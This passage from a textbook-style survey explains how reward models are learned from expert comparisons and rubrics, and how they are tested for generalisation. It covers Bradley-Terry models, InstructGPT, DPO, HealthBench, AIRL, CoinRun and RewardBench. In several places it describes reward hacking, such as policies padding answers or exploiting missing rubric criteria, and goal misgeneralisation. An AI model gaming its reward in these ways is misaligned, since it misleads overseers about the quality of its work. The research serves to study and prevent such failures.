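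The designer still has to supply ε, an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot provide. If the true w in the car example is 1, the cautious driver is 0.2 below the best. Setting her limit at 0.1 would therefore exclude the true reward, and adding more demonstrators would not restore it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while performance on validation tasks holds up. Where possible, it would be better to have each demonstrator first do a few tasks with a known reward, and to set the limit from how far they fall short of the best on those tasks.

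## Turning expert judgement into a reward

An expert's judgements of finished work show what she values more directly than her demonstrations do, because the learner has to infer what a demonstration was aiming for. But she can judge a few thousand outputs at most, and reinforcement learning may produce millions, so the designer needs a rule that scores the rest as the expert would. The designer can train a network on experts' comparisons of outputs, or have experts write down their criteria and use a language model to check each output against them.

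### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(expert prefers A to B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

This is reward-rational choice with two options and β fixed at 1. The probability that the expert prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A's reward is 1.1 higher, the odds are e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, so the expert prefers A 75% of the time. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1.1 corresponds to about 190 Elo points.

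The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. For text, designers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a number. Training minimises the same log loss as behaviour cloning, here the sum of log [1 ÷ P(the expert's choice)] over all comparisons.

Suppose the network scores A 1.1 higher than B. If the expert also prefers A, the comparison adds 0.29 to the loss, and if she prefers B, it adds 1.39. Training then pushes the reward of the option she chose up and the other down. The push is proportional to the probability the network assigned to the option she rejected, so it is three times as strong when she prefers B.

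Many comparisons together show how much better one output is than another, which a single comparison can't. If experts choose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's. But adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any of the predictions, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

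### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this method could train large networks with little human effort. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts in a simulator and learns by reinforcement learning from the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of video clips of the policy, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
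3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies for simulated robots did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat a standard program trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

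All these tasks already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner. The backflip is a better example of the method's purpose, because it isn't clear how to write a reward for it. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, and from those comparisons a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is clear, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This limits how much a single mistake can add to the loss. If the network's scores for two clips differ by 5 and the person picks the lower-scoring one, the comparison adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0.

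The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, one policy for Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. A reward model trained on a beginner's play may give inaccurate rewards for a better player's, so comparisons have to be collected throughout training as the policy improves.

### InstructGPT

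Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for InstructGPT, the model that resulted. Training had three stages:

1. GPT-3 learned by supervised fine-tuning from demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts.
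2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model practised on 31,000 prompts by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward and a KL penalty.

A contractor who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons, but these comparisons overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging their loss.

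The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, though GPT-3 has 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than its trainers' tastes, although both groups were hired through the same companies.

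The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors left out of their training 69.6% of the time. They may still have had room to improve, even though the training contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that level of agreement would mean that each contractor picks the better answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect reward model would match their choices equally often. If contractors always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect reward model would match them only 73% of the time. The true limit lies between these figures.

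### DPO: training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with price β, which RARO also uses. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = β × log (policy's probability ÷ starting probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

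The extra term takes too much computation to calculate, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. DPO puts the rest of the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has tripled the probability of the preferred answer and cut the probability of the other answer to a third of what it was. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 9 = 1.1, so the policy now implies a 75% probability that experts prefer the first answer.

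*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training much simpler and more stable. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. The main drawback of standard DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, usually between answers from the starting policy. A separate reward model can also score new answers that the policy produces during training, although the Pong experiment showed that such scores can be unreliable.

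### What has joined comparisons since

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models have developed. Early ones returned only a number, which policies trained on them could raise by writing longer or more impressive-sounding answers. Designers then turned to *judges*, language models that reason in writing before they choose between answers or score them. A judge can still prefer the more polished answer and make up reasons afterwards, so many recent systems give it a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often weighted and made for a single prompt.

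Rubrics have supplemented the older methods more than replaced them. Zhang and colleagues still use human comparisons to decide whether a judge is right. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions beat using either alone. Rubrics can be useful even where a verifier exists, because they can penalise a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

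### How a rubric becomes a number

To write good criteria, an expert must think about what the task requires before seeing any answers. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the writers see only the instruction, so they can't adapt the criteria to an answer they like. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about one requirement. The writers include requirements the user didn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two people write criteria independently, then a senior reviewer merges the lists and removes anything subjective or inessential. Most rubrics end up with four to six criteria.

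The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which graded the medical summaries in Google's search results, used a separate request to GPT-4.1 for every criterion. The usual score is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose a doctor writes this rubric for the parent whose child has had a fever for two days:

| Criterion | Weight |
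|---|---|
| Asks the child's age before suggesting a dose | 5 |
| Lists the signs that call for urgent care | 3 |
| Recommends plenty to drink | 2 |

A short reply that asks the child's age and recommends drinks but lists no warning signs scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A long, padded reply meets all three criteria and scores 1.0, even though it tells the parent to give paracetamol every hour. No criterion mentions how often to give it, so training on this reward would favour the dangerous reply.

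The doctor can add a fourth criterion, with weight 5, that any dosing advice must be safe. The short reply then scores 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 and the padded one 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67. Criteria like this are common. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria describe content that an answer should avoid. But experts can only write them for mistakes they foresee, and training may lead the policy to make other mistakes that the rubric doesn't penalise. This is how reward hacking occurs under rubrics.

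Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric at once and give the answer a single mark out of ten. Nobody has to choose exact weights, and the judge can take account of a mistake that no criterion names. This also takes fewer requests. With 16 answers and eight criteria, it takes 16 requests instead of the 128 needed when each criterion is marked separately. The disadvantage is that a mark of six doesn't show which criteria the answer failed to meet.

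### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle conversations about health, shows how much work large-scale expert rubrics take. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten criteria per conversation and 185 per physician. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of subject of real patients.

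A judge that applies these criteria is useful only if it marks them roughly as a physician would. HealthBench measures this with the *macro F1 score*. The F1 score for "met" is high only if the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and is usually right when it marks one as met. The macro F1 score is the average of this score and the F1 score for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

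Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did the physicians' agreement with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, later tested several graders on 52 of the original cases. They scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, below the physicians' 0.728 against one another, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. As with InstructGPT, matching the physicians' level of agreement would not prove that a judge is as good as possible.

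Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 marks given by physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two people marking at random, each giving "met" 77% of the time, would disagree on about 35%. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The odds of disagreement were two and a half times as high when a conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This supports the earlier suggestion that physicians may disagree because the question left something out, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

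Experts can improve a judge by showing it how they mark. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a GPT-4o judge that scored medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when the developers added examples marked by experts, and to 0.62 when they added scoring guidelines.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. They worked on medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each field:

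1. A stronger model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question.
3. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, either criterion by criterion or with one mark for the whole answer.
4. Reinforcement learning made the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely.

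In the criterion-by-criterion version, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The pitfalls were worded positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earned the weight by avoiding the mistake.

In the main baseline, the same judge marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another baseline, the judge also saw the reference answer. A third used the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

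The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than direct marking by judges on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 24% to about 31%. Marking the whole answer worked better than adding up weights. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because they missed what each question required.

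GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% gain may reflect what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but is better evidence that the trained model improved, because those questions have fixed answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics can help weaker judges, although not consistently. When a 7-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward, the trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 24.9% and 25.0%.

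### Who should write the rubric

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from different sources. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which come with physicians' criteria, and tested on another 1,000.

| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| Marks from a judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge that saw the reference answer | 31.7% |
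| A rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer in view | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a model-written rubric raised the score by about 8 points over a judge with neither. Using the reference answer to write the rubric raised it by 12. The difference between the physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that an expert who is short of time can write or approve one good answer and have a model turn it into criteria.

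The weights mattered less than the range of criteria. In a related test, rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, while full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. Adding missing criteria is therefore probably a better use of an expert's time than adjusting weights.

One drawback of reference answers is that a rubric based on one may reward resemblance to it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) made rubrics for sections of research papers with the original section in view, and these rubrics biased scores towards the human-written text. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics lists recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, the dose in the reference answer, as essential. An answer that gave good reasons for a different dose would lose those points.

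Human rubrics had a much larger advantage in RubricBench, which tests whether a judge picks the same answer as people do. Its 1,147 pairs of answers are deliberately hard. In many, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident. Reward models without rubrics were right 44% to 50% of the time, which is about chance level. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and human rubrics raised accuracy by a further 27 percentage points. The judges could apply good criteria but often failed to produce them, especially when the user had left a requirement unstated.

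The gap in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment was only 2.8 points, probably because training averages over many ordinary answers, and even a mediocre rubric ranks most of those correctly. RubricBench, by contrast, contains only pairs likely to mislead a judge.

Models may also be able to close the gap on RubricBench. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) argues that models tend to describe a good answer in general, when they should look for what separates a good answer from a slightly worse one. Its method reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics. The developers reported these figures themselves, so it would be premature to stop asking experts for criteria.

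### When a rubric makes the judge worse

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured how often each of two judges picked the better answer when given different rubrics. They used JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs of answers from subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers.

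| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Compared with using no rubric, rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four columns. Showing the model some sample answers first helped a great deal, but accuracy was still higher than with no rubric in only one column.

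Shen and colleagues identify several causes. Some criteria are so broad that nearly every answer meets them, and others favour the worse answer. Criteria can also overlap. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point each for being clear, well organised and easy to read, and 2 points for the correct dose. A readable answer with the wrong dose scores 3 out of 5, while a clumsy answer with the correct dose scores 2.

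The effect of overlap follows from a bound that they prove on the chance of a wrong verdict. For n criteria that are equally reliable and have equal weights, the bound depends on

effective number of criteria = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. If the errors are independent, ten criteria count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, ten criteria count as only 1.8, and adding ten more of the same kind raises this to 1.9. A long rubric can therefore contain very little information.

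Their method builds a rubric in five steps:

1. A model proposes criteria after seeing the prompt and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The program drops any criterion that prefers a weaker model's answers to a stronger model's, and any that largely repeats another.
4. It repeats the splitting and dropping until it has rejected a set number of proposals.
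5. It sets the weights so that criteria that tend to agree with one another don't count several times over.

On JudgeBench, this increased the average number of criteria per rubric from about seven to about 20. Most of the improvement came from the choice of criteria, since GPT-4o already reached 70.0% with equal weights. The rule for dropping criteria can fail when the stronger model isn't better in every respect. For example, if the weaker model's answers are pleasantly brief, the program may drop a useful criterion about length.

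### Choosing between comparisons and rubrics

Comparisons work better when experts recognise quality but can't say what it consists of, as with the backflip or a comedian's timing. They also suit tasks where experts can judge quickly and the designer can collect thousands of judgements. Their main drawback is that the resulting reward model is hard to inspect, so if it has learned to score long answers higher, nobody can find that rule and delete it.

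Rubrics are better when experts can state the requirements and when leaving one out could do harm. They also make it easier to explain a low score or change the standard. If the guidance on treating fever changes, the doctor can edit one criterion, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons.

It is often worth using both a rubric and expert comparisons. In the simplest combination, experts compare a few hundred pairs of answers, and the designer looks for pairs where the rubric scores don't match the experts' choices. A doctor would choose the short reply to the parent over the padded one, although the original rubric gave the short reply 0.7 and the padded one 1.0. If the designer asks her why, she will mention the hourly paracetamol, and the designer can add the missing criterion to the rubric.

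Comparisons can also set a rubric's weights. Suppose two replies differ only in that one asks the child's age and the other lists the warning signs, and doctors prefer the one that asks the age 75% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the weight for asking the age should then be about 1.1 higher than the weight for listing the warning signs. A designer can fit all the weights with the same loss used to train a reward model. This should take far fewer comparisons, because a rubric has a handful of weights rather than a network's billions.

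Before training on a rubric, the designer should set aside some of the experts' comparisons and test the judge on them with and without the rubric. If the judge does no better with it, as in most of Shen and colleagues' tests of unrefined rubrics, the rubric isn't ready to use as a reward.

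## Testing whether a learned reward generalises

Testing a learned reward on held-out comparisons from the same collection shows only whether it works on similar data. During training, the policy will produce outputs the experts never judged, and users will later bring tasks and conditions that nobody planned for. A designer can find out a good deal about how the reward will behave in both situations before running any reinforcement learning.

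### Four demands on a reward

| What is new | Example | Test before training a policy | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | Another parent asks about a fever | Comparisons on prompts kept out of training | Accuracy far below the training figure, or no better than always choosing the longer answer |
| The task | A parent asks about a burn | Comparisons on whole tasks kept out of training | Accuracy near chance, or high scores for burn advice that reads like good fever advice |
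| The difficulty | The feverish child also has a rare metabolic disorder | Comparisons on harder cases than any in training | Accuracy that drops with each level of difficulty |
| The environment or body | A shelf blocks the cart's short aisle | Scores for recorded or simulated runs, including the old solution and one that works now | The old solution still scores higher |

A reward can pass one of these tests and fail the next, so how the designer splits the data matters. If she splits comparisons at random, one comparison about a prompt can end up in the training set and another about the same prompt in the test set, and the test then partly measures how well the reward has memorised its training data. Splitting by prompt tests the reward on new examples, and splitting by task tests it on new tasks. She can often write the test for a changed environment by hand. For the cart, two runs are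 enough to start with, one that drives into the shelf and one that goes round by the long aisle.

### Why a reward can transfer when a policy cannot

When a shelf blocks the short aisle, a cart rewarded for reaching the charger can practise until it finds another route, but a cart with only a copied policy can't. This works only if the reward doesn't depend on the old route. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and some depend on the floor plan.

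The advantage of each action is one such reward. Suppose carts can't turn round inside an aisle. Turning left into the short aisle gives a return of 8 and turning right into the long aisle gives 4, so under the best policy left has an advantage of 0 and right an advantage of −4. A cart trained on these advantages in the old warehouse learns the best policy. After the shelf falls across the short aisle, each attempt to drive through still earns 0 and turning into the long aisle still earns −4, so the best policy under this reward is to push against the shelf for ever.

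As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) showed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an ordinary discriminator that sees situations and actions can end up with exactly this reward. Their method, AIRL, splits the discriminator's score into two parts:

score = g(situation) + γ × h(next situation) − h(situation)

D = exp(score) ÷ (exp(score) + policy's probability of the action)

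Here D is the estimated probability that the expert produced the step, and γ is the discount. The h terms have the form of reward shaping, so they can capture whatever depends on the old floor plan. After training, the designer discards h and trains a new policy on g. Because g depends only on the situation, not the action, it can't reward turning left for its own sake.

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward, like g, depends only on the situation, each action always has the same result in a given situation, and the situations are sufficiently linked. For example, g cannot express the reward of a driver who dislikes sharp turns, because that reward depends on the action. Even the constant can change which behaviour scores best when runs differ in length. If g is 2 points too high at every step, the short aisle is worth 12 and the long one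 16, so the cart takes the long one.

In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and trained a new policy on it in another. In a small maze, the demonstrations went round a wall on the left, and the new maze could be crossed only on the right. Only AIRL with a situation-only reward consistently reached the goal. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied by GAIL scored −58.8 with the damaged body. A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to move forwards by turning and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

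The restriction to situations also lowers performance when nothing changes. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the situation-only version scored 892 in the original environment, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840. A designer who never expects the body or surroundings to change has little reason to use the restriction.

### When theory guarantees transfer

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch experts who share an aim but work under different *dynamics*, the rules for how actions change the situation. Theorists had proved that two environments are enough if they differ in the right way and the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this difference between environments isn't enough when the learner has only demonstrations.

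One counterexample has two situations, and the experts want to be in one of them. In the first environment, actions make no difference to what happens next, so the expert acts at random. In the second, one action makes a slight difference. A learned reward with its sign flipped, which penalises what the experts want, fits their behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions control the outcome, a policy trained on that reward tends to leave the situation the experts value. Fitting the demonstrations, even from two environments, therefore doesn't show that a reward will transfer to another.

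What helps is that the environments differ a lot. Each one hides certain changes to the reward, in the sense that the expert would act the same with or without them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how differently two environments do this by an angle θ. If both experts come within a small amount ε of the best possible return under the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward in any other environment loses at most

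ε ÷ (constant × sin²(θ ÷ 2))

At an angle of 10°, this limit is 33 times as high as at 60°. With only one expert, the guarantee covers only environments similar to the expert's own. The constant can make the limit too loose to be useful for long tasks, so the result is better for deciding where to collect demonstrations than for certifying a particular reward. In a grid world, one expert acted in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind.

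In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration, picking the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two components. One is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The other comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

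The experiments used random environments with 20 situations and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The figures are the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten training environments were about equally different from each other. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

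| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward learned in all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned where the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a copied policy. Learning a reward did better only with demonstrations from several environments, and when some of those environments differed more than others, the advantage depended on choosing well among them.

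Another test used mazes, and the learner often asked for demonstrations in ones that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal and the expert wanders at random, the learner can infer that all the squares within reach are worth the same. When the learner chose the mazes, 20 demonstrations were as useful as 100 spread evenly over all the mazes. Villin and colleagues used programs as experts and knew how random their choices were. With human experts, misjudging their reliability adds further error.

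### When the training data leave the target open

The experiment that made this problem well known used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it by getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The agent could still avoid obstacles but was pursuing a different goal, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

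"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same reward on every training level, so even 100,000 levels give the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. Which one it learns then depends on which its network picks up more easily.

An agent can succeed without having learned the goal, so a test should compare its success rate with that of a policy that ignores the goal. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A coin that lies on the way to the right-hand end is easy to collect by accident, and better avoidance of monsters and lava might explain the difference between the two agents.

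More varied training largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Evidently, a little variation can help a lot if it separates the goal from whatever usually accompanies it.

The fault in CoinRun was in the policy, but a learned reward can fail in the same way. If an expert compares clips from the original levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end both predict all her choices. Likewise, if the better answer in all the doctor's comparisons was also the longer one, accuracy on more such comparisons can't show whether the reward favours good medicine or length. The designer should list the features that always went with success in the training data and make pairs that separate them. In CoinRun, one clip would show the player taking a coin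 halfway along and stopping, and the other would show the player running past the coin to the end. In medicine, the doctor could shorten a good answer and pad a bad one.

### Inverse reward design

The pairs that separate two goals help only if the designer thinks of both. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to deal with what she overlooked in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). As with the doctor's fever criteria, the learner treats the written reward as evidence about the true one:

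P(written reward, given the true one) is proportional to exp(β × true return of the policy that the written reward produces in the designer's environment)

This is reward-rational choice again, where the options are the rewards she could have written.

Suppose the designer wrote the cart's reward for a dry warehouse, and the cart now works in one with oil on the floor of the short aisle. The oil may be harmless, or driving through it may do 20 points of damage. Her warehouse had no oil, so she would have written the same reward in either case, and the written reward doesn't change the learner's probabilities. Say the probability that the oil is harmless is 90%. The short aisle is worth 8 points if the oil is harmless and −12 if it isn't, or 6 on average, and the long aisle is worth 4 in both cases. A cart that maximises the average drives through the oil, while one that maximises the worst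 case takes the long aisle.

So the caution comes from the planning rule as much as from the inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested such a cautious rule in a grid world where the designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally crossed the lava, while one using the cautious rule mostly went round it.

If the oil turns out to be harmless, avoiding it loses the cart 4 points on every trip. Real environments also usually contain something new, so a planner that avoids everything unfamiliar will get little done. It is often better to ask, since one question about oil would establish whether the cart needs to avoid it on future trips.

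### From easy tasks to harder ones

Experts often can't label the hardest cases, because there are too few experts or the cases are too hard for them. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues tested a possible way around this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and trained reward models with human supervision only on levels 1 to 3. The reward models then scored solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5, and the scores were good enough to pick out better solutions and to train a policy. When a model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, using the reward model's scores to choose among them gave the right answer to 52.5% of a 500-problem test that covered all five levels. Current models do far better, but the result supported the idea that a reward model can judge solutions to harder problems than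 the ones people labelled.

The evidence since then is mixed. *ProcessBench* (2024), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems. Reward models that scored individual steps typically failed to generalise beyond the easier problems they were trained on, and general language models prompted to criticise the solutions did better. However, a reward model the same team trained on a large set of human step labels also beat the existing reward models. Generalisation therefore seems to depend on the quality of the labels for easy problems as well as on the difficulty of the test.

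A reward model may be less accurate on hard tasks because they have more steps or because it judges each step less accurately. A model that judges each step correctly 98% of the time will judge a whole five-step solution without error 90% of the time, but a 20-step solution only 67% of the time. If accuracy per step stays the same on hard tasks, the designer can have several judges check each step. If it falls, the hard problems involve something the model didn't learn from the easy ones, and she needs labels for at least some of them. This comparison is possible only when experts can still recognise the right answer, and later sections cover the case where they can't.

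Mathematics is also a favourable subject because a valid step is valid at any level of difficulty. In medicine, what counts as a good answer can change as cases get harder. Reassuring a parent is right for most childhood fevers but wrong for the rare dangerous one, so a reward model trained on simple cases may learn to favour reassurance even when the fever is dangerous.

### Does a benchmark score predict a good policy?

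*RewardBench 2* (2025), by Saumya Malik and colleagues, is a widely used test of reward models for language. It uses new prompts written by people, covering areas that include factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics and safety. Most questions offer one good answer and three worse ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. Random guessing gets 25% of these right. A reward model that beats each worse answer 80% of the time, independently, gets only 51% right, so these scores look low next to those from paired comparisons.

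The scores predicted results well when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished answers, but less well in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with a low-scoring reward model did badly, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy, particularly if the reward model and the policy had been built from different base models.

Noam Razin and colleagues offered an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, and a reward model always scores the right kind higher, but by only 0.1 points. Under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, the best policy gives the right kind 52% of the time. If the gap is 4 points, it does so 98% of the time, even though both reward models have perfect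 accuracy. Multiplying the reward enlarges all the gaps, but it enlarges the noise too. The size of the gaps also depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another badly.

A public benchmark is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of reward models. To choose among them, the designer should sample several answers per prompt from the policy she intends to train, have experts rank some of the answers, and check both whether each model's scores match the experts' order and how widely the scores are spread.

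### Robot rewards for new objects

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, deal with robots that meet objects missing from their demonstrations. If someone has shown a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, a learned reward may apply to paintbrushes and nothing else. GIFT leaves that reward alone and changes what it sees:

1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary runs in the same scene and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies".
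2. When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it matters for that intent.
3. If it does, the program treats it as the matching object from training. Modelling clay becomes a paintbrush, and anything irrelevant becomes a distractor.
4. The old reward scores the run with the substituted objects.

Amin and colleagues tested how well learned rewards generalise on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the reward picked the run a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by about 7% on two simpler tasks. Methods based on appearance or wording confused the paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush. A language model that matched objects without first stating an intent missed many relevant ones. GIFT also chose suitable objects in two tasks with a real robot arm.

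The demonstration is consistent with more than one intent, just as the CoinRun levels were consistent with more than one goal. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want all art supplies or only things for painting, and the clay belongs in the bag only if they want all art supplies. GIFT relies on the language model's common sense to choose between these intents. Amin and colleagues note that it may pick the wrong level of generality and doesn't yet request clarification when the intent is uncertain. The experiments also supplied the names of the objects, which a robot in a kitchen would have to work out from its camera images.

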